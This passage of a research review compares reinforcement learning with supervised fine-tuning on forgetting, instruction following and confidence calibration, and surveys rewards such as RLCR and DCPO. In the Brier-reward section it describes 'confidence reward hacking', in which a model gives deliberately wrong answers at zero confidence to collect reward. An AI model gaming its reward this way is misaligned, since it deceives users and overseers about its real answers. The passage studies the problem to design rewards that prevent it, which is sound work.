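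*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal of MIT, offers an explanation. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has just written, so it can only strengthen tendencies the model already had. SFT trains the model to reproduce text from another source, even if the model would have been very unlikely to write it.

The paper tests this in a toy experiment. The researchers first trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. The digit task required only the right parity, so any even label was correct for an even digit.

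Suppose that the network, when shown a 4, gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each of the five odd labels 4%. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by raising each even label to 20%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then ln(0.20/0.16), or 0.22. An SFT dataset might instead label every even digit "0". A network that imitates it perfectly raises that label from 16% to 100%, a divergence of ln(1/0.16), or 1.83, which is about eight times as large for the same accuracy.

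Across about 500 runs and saved versions for each training method, the KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method had trained it. Changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activity for 52% to 55%. The researchers also calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

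They found the same pattern when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning left the average on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it substantially for the same gain on the new task. Because they tried dozens of settings for each method, with overlapping learning rates, a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. KL divergence was a weaker predictor here, accounting for 71% of the variation.

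Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while learning from both good and bad answers by other models caused about as much as SFT. The protection of old skills therefore comes from the source of the text rather than from penalizing wrong answers. SFT on the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning, so imitation does little harm when the examples are close to what the model might have written.

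The paper also proves that, for an idealized model, training of this kind ends at the correct solution closest to the starting point. Real networks don't meet the proof's assumptions, and GRPO's small groups add randomness. In the toy example by Lochab, Li and Zhang, training settled on one of three equally likely correct outputs, the farthest a correct solution could be from the starting point.

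In follow-up work, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained the same Qwen model on science questions and measured the damage to the groups of attention heads behind its earlier skills. Reinforcement learning preserved more of them than SFT did but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence didn't fully predict the forgetting, which complicates the earlier explanation. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) tries to give SFT the same protection by training the model to imitate a target that moves away from its starting point in small steps.

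### What a small drift can hide

The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover general knowledge, common sense, popular misconceptions, following format instructions and writing short programs. None measures how well a model writes, converses or expresses uncertainty when it lacks an answer. A model could have a low KL divergence from its starting point and still lose one of these skills, because KL divergence is an average over many tokens and a single token can change the rest of a response.

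The refusals in Shi, Zhao and Song's experiment are an example. After math training with a verifier, their Qwen model declined 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. If nothing else in its responses had changed, the divergence would be

0.30 · ln(0.30/0.08) + 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.92) ≈ 0.21

Over a 200-token response, that is about 0.001 per token. Huan and colleagues measured 0.019 for an RLVR model they considered well preserved, so the loss of most refusals could easily go unnoticed in such a figure.

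*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much damage a given drift can do:

loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the length of the response in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With B = 1, H = 200 and D = 0.001, the limit is 0.32, so even this small drift could lower a success rate by as much as 32 percentage points. The proof also uses D for the old task, which the usual KL penalty doesn't measure. *RL Forgets!* argues that the penalty prevents forgetting only when the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

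*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to measuring the qualities that these benchmarks leave out. It fine-tuned several models on school math, then used reward models to score the helpfulness and safety of their responses to other requests. Both scores fell as the models moved further from their starting points. Helpfulness dropped in all of them at a drift of around 0.3 per token, far more than the drift in Huan and colleagues' RLVR model. Larger models lost less, whereas in *RL's Razor* SFT caused as much forgetting at 14 billion parameters as at 3 billion.

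### Following instructions after math training

Reports of losses most often concern instruction following. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test called MathIF from 420 math problems with added instructions, such as to answer in Chinese, use no commas or end with a set phrase. A program checks whether each response follows all the added instructions. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models tested, followed them all on 50.7% of the problems.

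To find out what training contributes, they trained four base models on math problems, either by SFT on solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B or by RLVR. In a variant of RLVR, the model also earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning in the designated tags. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of fully obeyed prompts out of 420:

| | Before training | SFT | RLVR | RLVR with format reward |
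|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

RLVR lowered the count for all four models, but for three of them by only two to eight prompts, which chance could explain. The drop of 23 prompts for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to attribute to chance, and SFT on the same problems lowered that model's count by 34. Adding the small format reward recovered most of the loss from RLVR but reduced the gain in math by about a quarter. It didn't help the two models that already specialized in math.

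None of these base models obeyed more than 16% of the prompts before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about how RLVR affects a model that already follows instructions well. The evidence on such models is more reassuring, since Huan and colleagues' RLVR model kept its IFEval score, as did DeepSeek's model during R1's first reinforcement learning stage. Among finished models of the same size, Qwen3-32B obeyed 43.8% of the MathIF prompts, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, obeyed only 15.5%. Like R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero probably never learned to follow instructions well.

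Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning and obedience, but one of their own experiments suggests that it needn't be steep. They continued training a small distilled model with RLVR and cut off its responses at different lengths:

| Limit on response length | Average math score | Prompts obeyed, of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.1 | 72 |
| 1,000 tokens | 28.7 | 80 |
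| 2,000 tokens | 36.3 | 69 |
| 4,000 tokens | 40.0 | 71 |
| 8,000 tokens | 39.8 | 60 |

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained almost four points in math and succeeded on one fewer prompt. Doubling the limit made it fail eleven more prompts and did not improve its math score any further.

Format instructions also differ from most neglected skills in that a program can check them, so developers can include them in the verifier's reward, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on IFBench, a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar constraints. That research found that such training improves precise instruction following, although models tend to overfit to the constraints they practiced.

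### Harm from reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning model may break an instruction even if training left its ability to follow instructions intact, because it writes thousands of words between reading the instruction and answering. Fu and colleagues tested this without changing any weights. Repeating the instructions at the end of the chain of thought raised the share of prompts Qwen3-32B followed from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. They also made a small model reason longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop, and it followed fewer instructions the longer it reasoned.

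Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, isolated the effect of step-by-step reasoning by giving the same models the same requests twice, once normally and once with an instruction to reason first. Most were ordinary chat models, so reasoning training can't explain the difference. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse when they reasoned. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. The drop was smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained to reason. It scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it.

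The researchers read through the responses and found that reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with odd requirements about letters or words. It hurt when the model focused on the content and broke a word limit, or added a helpful translation to a reply that was supposed to be in one language. In the models whose internals they could inspect, reasoning usually reduced attention to the instructions while the model wrote the answer.

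They found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and how well the model followed instructions, which seems to contradict MathIF. But the tasks differ. In math, a long chain of thought often means the problem is hard, and that difficulty alone could produce a correlation. The test with "Wait" avoids this objection, but Fu and colleagues ran it on only one small model.

Several remedies work without retraining the answering model. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide whether a request needs reasoning, which brought Llama 3 8B back up to 69.7%. Asking the model to check and revise its first response worked better for some models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% without reasoning, 57.7% with it, and 74.3% with reasoning and a check, so extra reasoning can also improve instruction following if it focuses on the instructions.

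Models are worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models, including R1 and GPT-OSS, to reason in a certain language, format or length. Every model complied in fewer than 25% of its chains of thought, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't reward compliance with these instructions.

### Replaying general data

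When training does erode a skill, the obvious remedy is to keep practicing it. Ouyang and colleagues did so in 2022 by mixing in ordinary text. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, applied the idea to RLVR in models that read images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems alone, and then with general data such as text recognition and locating objects in pictures. Four of their nine tests show the pattern:

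| | LISA (outlining a described object) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MathVerse (math with diagrams) | MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Replay, changing weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 34.2 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered only two of the nine scores, LISA substantially and OCRBench v2 by less than a point, although the paper presents the loss of general skills as a consistent problem. Replay with equal weights removed the loss on LISA but also part of the gain in reasoning. Adding a KL penalty to this replay left LISA at 65.1 and lowered MathVerse further, to 34.0.

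Phan and colleagues' own method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each training objective as it goes. For every objective k it calculates a priority s from two terms. The first is the average loss over an earlier stretch of training divided by the average over the latest stretch, which is above 1 while the model is still improving. The second measures how much the loss fluctuates. The weights are then

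λ_k = K · exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where K is the number of objectives and T is 5 by default. An objective that the model has already mastered, such as putting its answer in the right format, stops improving and fluctuating, so its weight falls.

With changing weights, the model kept its gains in reasoning and did slightly better than the untrained model on both perception tests. The formula doesn't fully explain this result. If a format reward the model has mastered has a priority of 1.0 and a fluctuating accuracy reward has a priority of 1.3, their weights differ by only about 6% (exp(0.3/5) ≈ 1.06). Perhaps the weights matter mainly early in training, when some rewards converge up to three times as fast as others.

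The paper also cites MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which stayed close to its starting model on perception tests. Its developers trained it with both verifiers and human preferences, but they haven't disclosed the details of the mixture. Both results come from image models and involve skills with checkable answers, whereas replaying prose or conversation requires some way to judge it.

### Mismatched budgets, memorized problems and unreadable answers

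Many of these comparisons depend on scores that may reflect the format of a model's answers as well as its skill. In Phan and colleagues' results, a reasoning model called Vision-R1-7B scores exactly 0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams on which its starting model scores 67.6. The scoring program probably couldn't read its answers, since the model surely hadn't lost every relevant skill. The same problem can inflate gains. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6.2 on the multiple-choice test ScienceQA before training, well below what guessing would achieve, and 64.9 after RLVR with replay. Much of that rise probably came from giving answers in the expected form.

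Tu and colleagues examined three further sources of error in RLVR research. One is the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time, so giving the trained model more attempts than its predecessor can create an improvement out of nothing. They retested published models with the same prompts and verifier, averaging 32 single attempts per problem:

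| Model and test | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B, AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

The position paper compares 14 scores in this way, of which eight fell and six rose. It concludes that several well-known gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions. But the comparison retests only the trained models, not the ones they started from, so it supports a weaker claim, that published scores can be too high or too low. AIME also has just 30 problems a year, and changing the random seed or the sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points.

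Memorized test problems are another source of error. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of a problem and asked them to complete and solve it. Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH-500 but none from the newer AIME 2025. A Llama 3 model correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems. AIME problems are harder, which may explain part of the difference, but the Qwen model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

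Huan and colleagues used this model to compare SFT with RLVR. Its rise on MATH-500, from 60.4 to 87.8, may therefore include some recall. Recall is much harder to credit for its rise on AIME 2025, from 9.3 to 38.0, so the improvement in math looks real, though its size is uncertain. The transferability index is uncertain too, because it divides every other change by the gain in math.

The third problem is that a model can raise its score by declining fewer questions. To detect this, Tu and colleagues compare accuracy only on factual questions that all the models in a family attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the shared questions, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also attempted more questions than V3, but its accuracy on the shared ones was higher, at 34.6% against 27.5%.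 This suggests that R1 was better at recalling facts, as well as answering more often.

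## Overconfidence and the rewards that correct it (from July 2025)

A model that answers nearly every question does less harm if it also flags the answers it is unsure of, because users can then check them. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Most language models express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and rewarding only correct answers does nothing to fix this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) showed that adding one term to the reward can remove most of the overconfidence on the kind of question used in training. Later papers disagree about whether the extra term reduces accuracy.

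### Measuring calibration with ten answers

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, calculated by grouping answers by confidence and weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in five answers, of which three are right, and 50% confidence in another five, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.3 (0.9 against 0.6) and 0.1 (0.5 against 0.4), so the ECE is 0.2.

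The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 50%, every answer adds 0.25. The total is 2.90 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.29. Lower is better for both measures.

If the model's confidence had been 50% for every answer, its ECE would be a perfect 0, since half the answers are right, but its confidence would no longer help identify the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model whose confidence is always 50%, 0.6 for the original example, and 1 for a model whose right answers all have higher confidence than its wrong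 ones.

### Overconfidence before RLVR

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsened its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report to support the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they raise accuracy. GPT-4 was nevertheless much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. On practice material for the US medical licensing examination, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

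Learning to predict text directly encourages calibration. If a word follows a certain phrase 30% of the time, a model has the lowest average loss when it gives that word a probability of 0.3. SFT uses the same loss, but preference training doesn't. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version trained with SFT alone were better calibrated than the version trained with both SFT and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

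The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested chat models only in the chat format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of training.

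Newer models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in a preregistered study. The models' confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models estimated the age at which a person would die. On average, they put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was about 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 80%, when it was 92%.

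Calibration also varies a lot between different companies' models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors on SimpleQA of 0.10 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured with a smoothed version of ECE. No comparable figures seem to be public for the leading models of late 2026.

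### Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated samples

The results of such studies depend on where the confidence figure comes from. Researchers can ask the model to state a number, calculate one from the probabilities of the tokens in its response, or sample several responses and count how many agree. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tried all of these on Qwen3-8B after training it with RLVR on about 40,000 math problems. These are the averages over five math tests:

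| Source of the confidence figure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| Token probabilities | 0.172 | 0.843 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.129 | 0.904 |

When the model had to give its confidence as a number, the average was 97%, but 60% of its answers were right. Its samples disagreed more on the problems it tended to get wrong, so they still contained the information needed to tell good answers from bad, but its stated confidence mostly failed to reflect this. Sampling ten responses recovers the information slowly, taking 3.2 seconds per question instead of 0.4.

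Token probabilities can mislead when they cover only the final answer. Once the chain of thought has reached an answer, the model only has to copy it, so it gives those tokens a high probability whether or not the answer is right. Damani and colleagues found that these probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated confidence was no better, with an ECE of 0.37.

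### Why rewarding only correct answers favors certainty

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B the rest. If A is correct, RLVR rewards only A until the model almost always gives that answer. High confidence is then justified for that question, but the model may be just as confident in a wrong answer to a new question.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further, claiming that an optimal model puts all its probability on a single response unless the objective rewards variety. The proof by Lochab and colleagues implies that this is true only if there is exactly one correct response, though chance during sampling can still make a model settle on one of several correct responses.

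The ordinary reward does not depend on stated confidence, and studies have found different changes in that confidence during training. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. When Ni and colleagues trained the same model on the same set of problems, its average stated confidence on five math tests hardly changed, from 98.3% to 97.4%, but it had almost no room to rise.

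A model's ECE can improve without any change in its confidence if its accuracy rises toward that confidence. In Ma and colleagues' results, accuracy on five math tests rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. But the AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, only slightly better than chance, so stated confidence had become less useful for finding errors.

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of random events, with a reward that is highest on average for accurate predictions. GRPO made them highly overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. PPO and RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, left them well calibrated.

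Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 0.85 and 0.95. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. When the event happens, the prediction of 0.95 scores 0.11 higher than the other. When it doesn't, it scores 1.10 lower. Over many trials these differences nearly cancel, slightly favoring 0.85. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the differences equal in size, so the better-scoring prediction always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The prediction of 0.95 then gets +1 in 90% of trials and −1 in the rest, which pushes the model toward certainty.

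### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives its answer, analyzes how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

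p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That average is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and only 0.20 for stating 1. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.6 in both cases.

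Without the reward for correctness, the Brier term would favor deliberately wrong answers. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score, while a sincere answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and prove which rewards prevent it. RLCR's reward does, but it wouldn't if the Brier term had a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, a sincere answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, less than the 0 the model would get for being wrong on purpose. A logarithmic penalty has this problem at any weight. Tan and colleagues report that models learn to exploit such rewards on practical datasets.

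Wu and colleagues derived the same formula as RLCR's reward from the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They rescaled those penalties and averaged them over every confidence threshold from 0 to 1. They had first tried stating a threshold in each training prompt, but the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold was.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 math problems. They removed relevant paragraphs from many of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack facts it needed. They tested each trained model on the kind of task it was trained on and on several others, from trivia to graduate-level science.

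| Training | Accuracy, practiced task | ECE, practiced task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (math comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
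| Math, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

With the ordinary reward, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its ECE was also 0.37 because its stated confidence was close to 100% on every question. On the other tasks, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Training therefore made calibration worse on those tasks, but the increase was small compared with the overconfidence the base model already had.

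RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the error, but what remained was still large. When the model gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences it assigned them often added up to more than 1, though only one of the answers could be right.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still just 0.09, and it used 113 tokens per response instead of 249.

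### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In March 2026, Ma and colleagues argued that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. They proved that, for an overconfident model, the change that raises accuracy fastest points partly against the one that improves calibration fastest, assuming the model tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, with 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 89%, far above its accuracy. One way to lower that average is to give more wrong responses, because the model is less confident in them, while giving more right responses raises it.

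This doesn't contradict the theorem behind RLCR, which describes the best possible model, because the proof by Ma and colleagues describes a single step towards that model. The conflict is only partial, and it vanishes once confidence matches accuracy. If training can adjust the probability of each response separately, their formula implies that the cosine of the angle between the two directions is minus the correlation between confidence and correctness. With a correlation of 0.2, the angle is about 102 degrees, and a step between the two directions still improves both. In the example, the model could keep its right answers and state a lower number.

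GRPO creates a more practical problem by giving every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven with 95% confidence and one with 50%. Under the ordinary reward, this group has no effect. Under RLCR, the seven each get a reward of −0.90 and the eighth gets −0.25, which gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65. The update then makes the eighth answer's faulty reasoning more likely, along with its lower confidence.

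Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which separates correctness from calibration in training. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the stated-confidence tokens get one based only on calibration. The calibration reward is −|q − target|, where the target combines the answer's correctness with the share of the group's answers that were right. Without this separation, average accuracy on five math tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258.

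Tan and colleagues object that this calibration reward isn't always highest when the model states the true probability. Suppose the target gives equal weight to its two parts and 60% of the group's answers are right. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right would get the most reward by stating 0.8, although its true chance of being right is 0.6.

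Four studies have compared some of these rewards on math. The table gives accuracy, with the calibration error in parentheses, for models that had to state their confidence:

| | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% (0.26) | 72.7% (0.10) | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 36.1% (0.560) | 39.5% (0.177) | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% (0.372) | 56.5% (0.139) | 60.8% (0.128) |
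| Ni and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.2% (0.339) | 53.9% (0.105) | 58.8% (0.139) |

(Wu and colleagues used BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and trained with the same reward formula as RLCR.)

RLCR's reward greatly improved calibration in every study. Accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 3.4 points to a loss of 6.3. Ni and colleagues report larger losses, 9.9 points for RLCR and 5.0 for DCPO, because they compare both with an ordinary model that scored 63.8% without having to state its confidence. Requiring that model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, so a user who wants a confidence figure from the model itself would see part of these losses even without RLCR or DCPO.

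Such a wide range suggests that the size of the loss depends on the starting model and the training algorithm. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, and Wu and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO. The losses of close to a point or more came from GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model that stated 98% confidence before training in Ni and colleagues' tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can learn only from confidence values the model samples. A model that always states 95% or more therefore cannot learn that 50% would sometimes earn a higher reward.

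Showing the model examples of doubt before RLCR might help, but it can also reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues first ran a short round of SFT on 500 analyses of uncertainty, AUROC on math rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that models trained with RLCR or DCPO mostly state one of a few confidence values, and give the same values to right and wrong answers. In Ni and colleagues' test on the AMC 2024 competition, more than 99% of the RLCR model's responses fell in the lowest or highest confidence range. GRPO may contribute to these extremes because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every answer in a group is right, even a small difference in confidence produces large advantages that push the model's confidence toward 1. When every answer is wrong, the advantages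 push it toward 0.

Ni and colleagues avoid the conflict by leaving the model unchanged and training a small separate network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a response is right. The network is trained on the responses and verdicts that RLVR already produces. The model keeps its accuracy of 63.8%, and the network's predictions have an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. The network adds only about 0.2 milliseconds per response, but it needs access to the model's internals, and the model's own stated confidence doesn't improve.

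This result also weakens Ma and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations too much for a later repair to work. They based this on a classifier with an AUROC of only 0.575 on the trained model, but that classifier used token statistics. Ni and colleagues trained their own network on internal activity after RLVR had finished, and it reached about 0.87. Overconfidence therefore seems to occur mainly because the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect uncertainty that is still present in its internal activity.

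### Better confidence after longer thought

Reasoning can also make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat versions from the same four families. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 settings. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B was about as accurate as the chat version (72.7% against 71.8%), but its ECE was 0.042 instead of 0.129. The chat version stated about 85% or 95% confidence for more than four-fifths of the questions.

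The paper prints the same 16 scores for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, presumably because of a copying error, so its comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off is unreliable.

The tests of why reasoning helps are more informative. Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at different points in their chains of thought and found that the reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as their reasoning went on. They then edited the distilled model's completed reasoning and asked for its confidence again. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the passages in which it considered alternatives or went back over its steps raised the ECE to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150).

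Chat models could imitate the habit without further training. With three examples of such reasoning in the prompt, the ECE of the chat model GLM-4-32B fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Making reasoning models continue with "Wait" didn't reliably help, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

These findings are compatible with those of Damani and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues compared released models, not the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's distilled models had learned only by imitation. RLVR may indirectly improve the confidence a model states by teaching it to consider alternatives, even though the reward doesn't correct that number. The ordinary model in Damani and colleagues' experiment wrote only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which left little room to consider alternatives.

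The results are also compatible with the earlier finding that reasoning models abstain less, because a model may state a reasonable probability when asked how sure it is and still give a definite answer when it isn't asked.

Michael and colleagues also found that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on questions about age at death (ECE of 0.037 against 0.150). But a model can calculate those probabilities from published life tables, so the test may depend more on arithmetic than on whether a model can recognize its own errors.

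### From math to facts and long answers

Ni and colleagues tested whether models that learn to state their confidence accurately on math problems also do so on five sets of factual questions. All their models answered about 31% of these questions correctly. Training for correctness alone lowered ECE slightly, from 0.638 to 0.612, while DCPO lowered it to 0.483 and RLCR to 0.354. The RLCR model had an ECE of only 0.105 on math, but on the factual questions it still stated 62% confidence on average, twice its accuracy.

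The math-trained model of Wu and colleagues shows the same partial transfer. On SimpleQA, where it answered only about 6% of questions correctly, its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but were still far too high overall. Wu and colleagues also tried taking confidence scores from PPO's extra network, which estimates the expected reward. This gave the lowest calibration error of all on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but the error on SimpleQA was 0.67.

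Networks that read a model's internal activity don't reliably transfer either. Ni and colleagues' network, trained on math, reached an ECE of 0.104 on the factual questions, much better than any of the stated numbers. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit from moving similar predictors between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Its predictors worked better on new questions that required the same kind of reasoning as the training questions.

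All these tests use short questions with known answers. A long answer such as a biography needs a separate confidence for each claim, since the writer may be sure of a person's profession but unsure of their birth date. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to break its answer into claims and state a confidence for each. They trained directly on long answers, so their work doesn't test transfer from math, but it does show why RLCR's reward is hard to apply to long answers.

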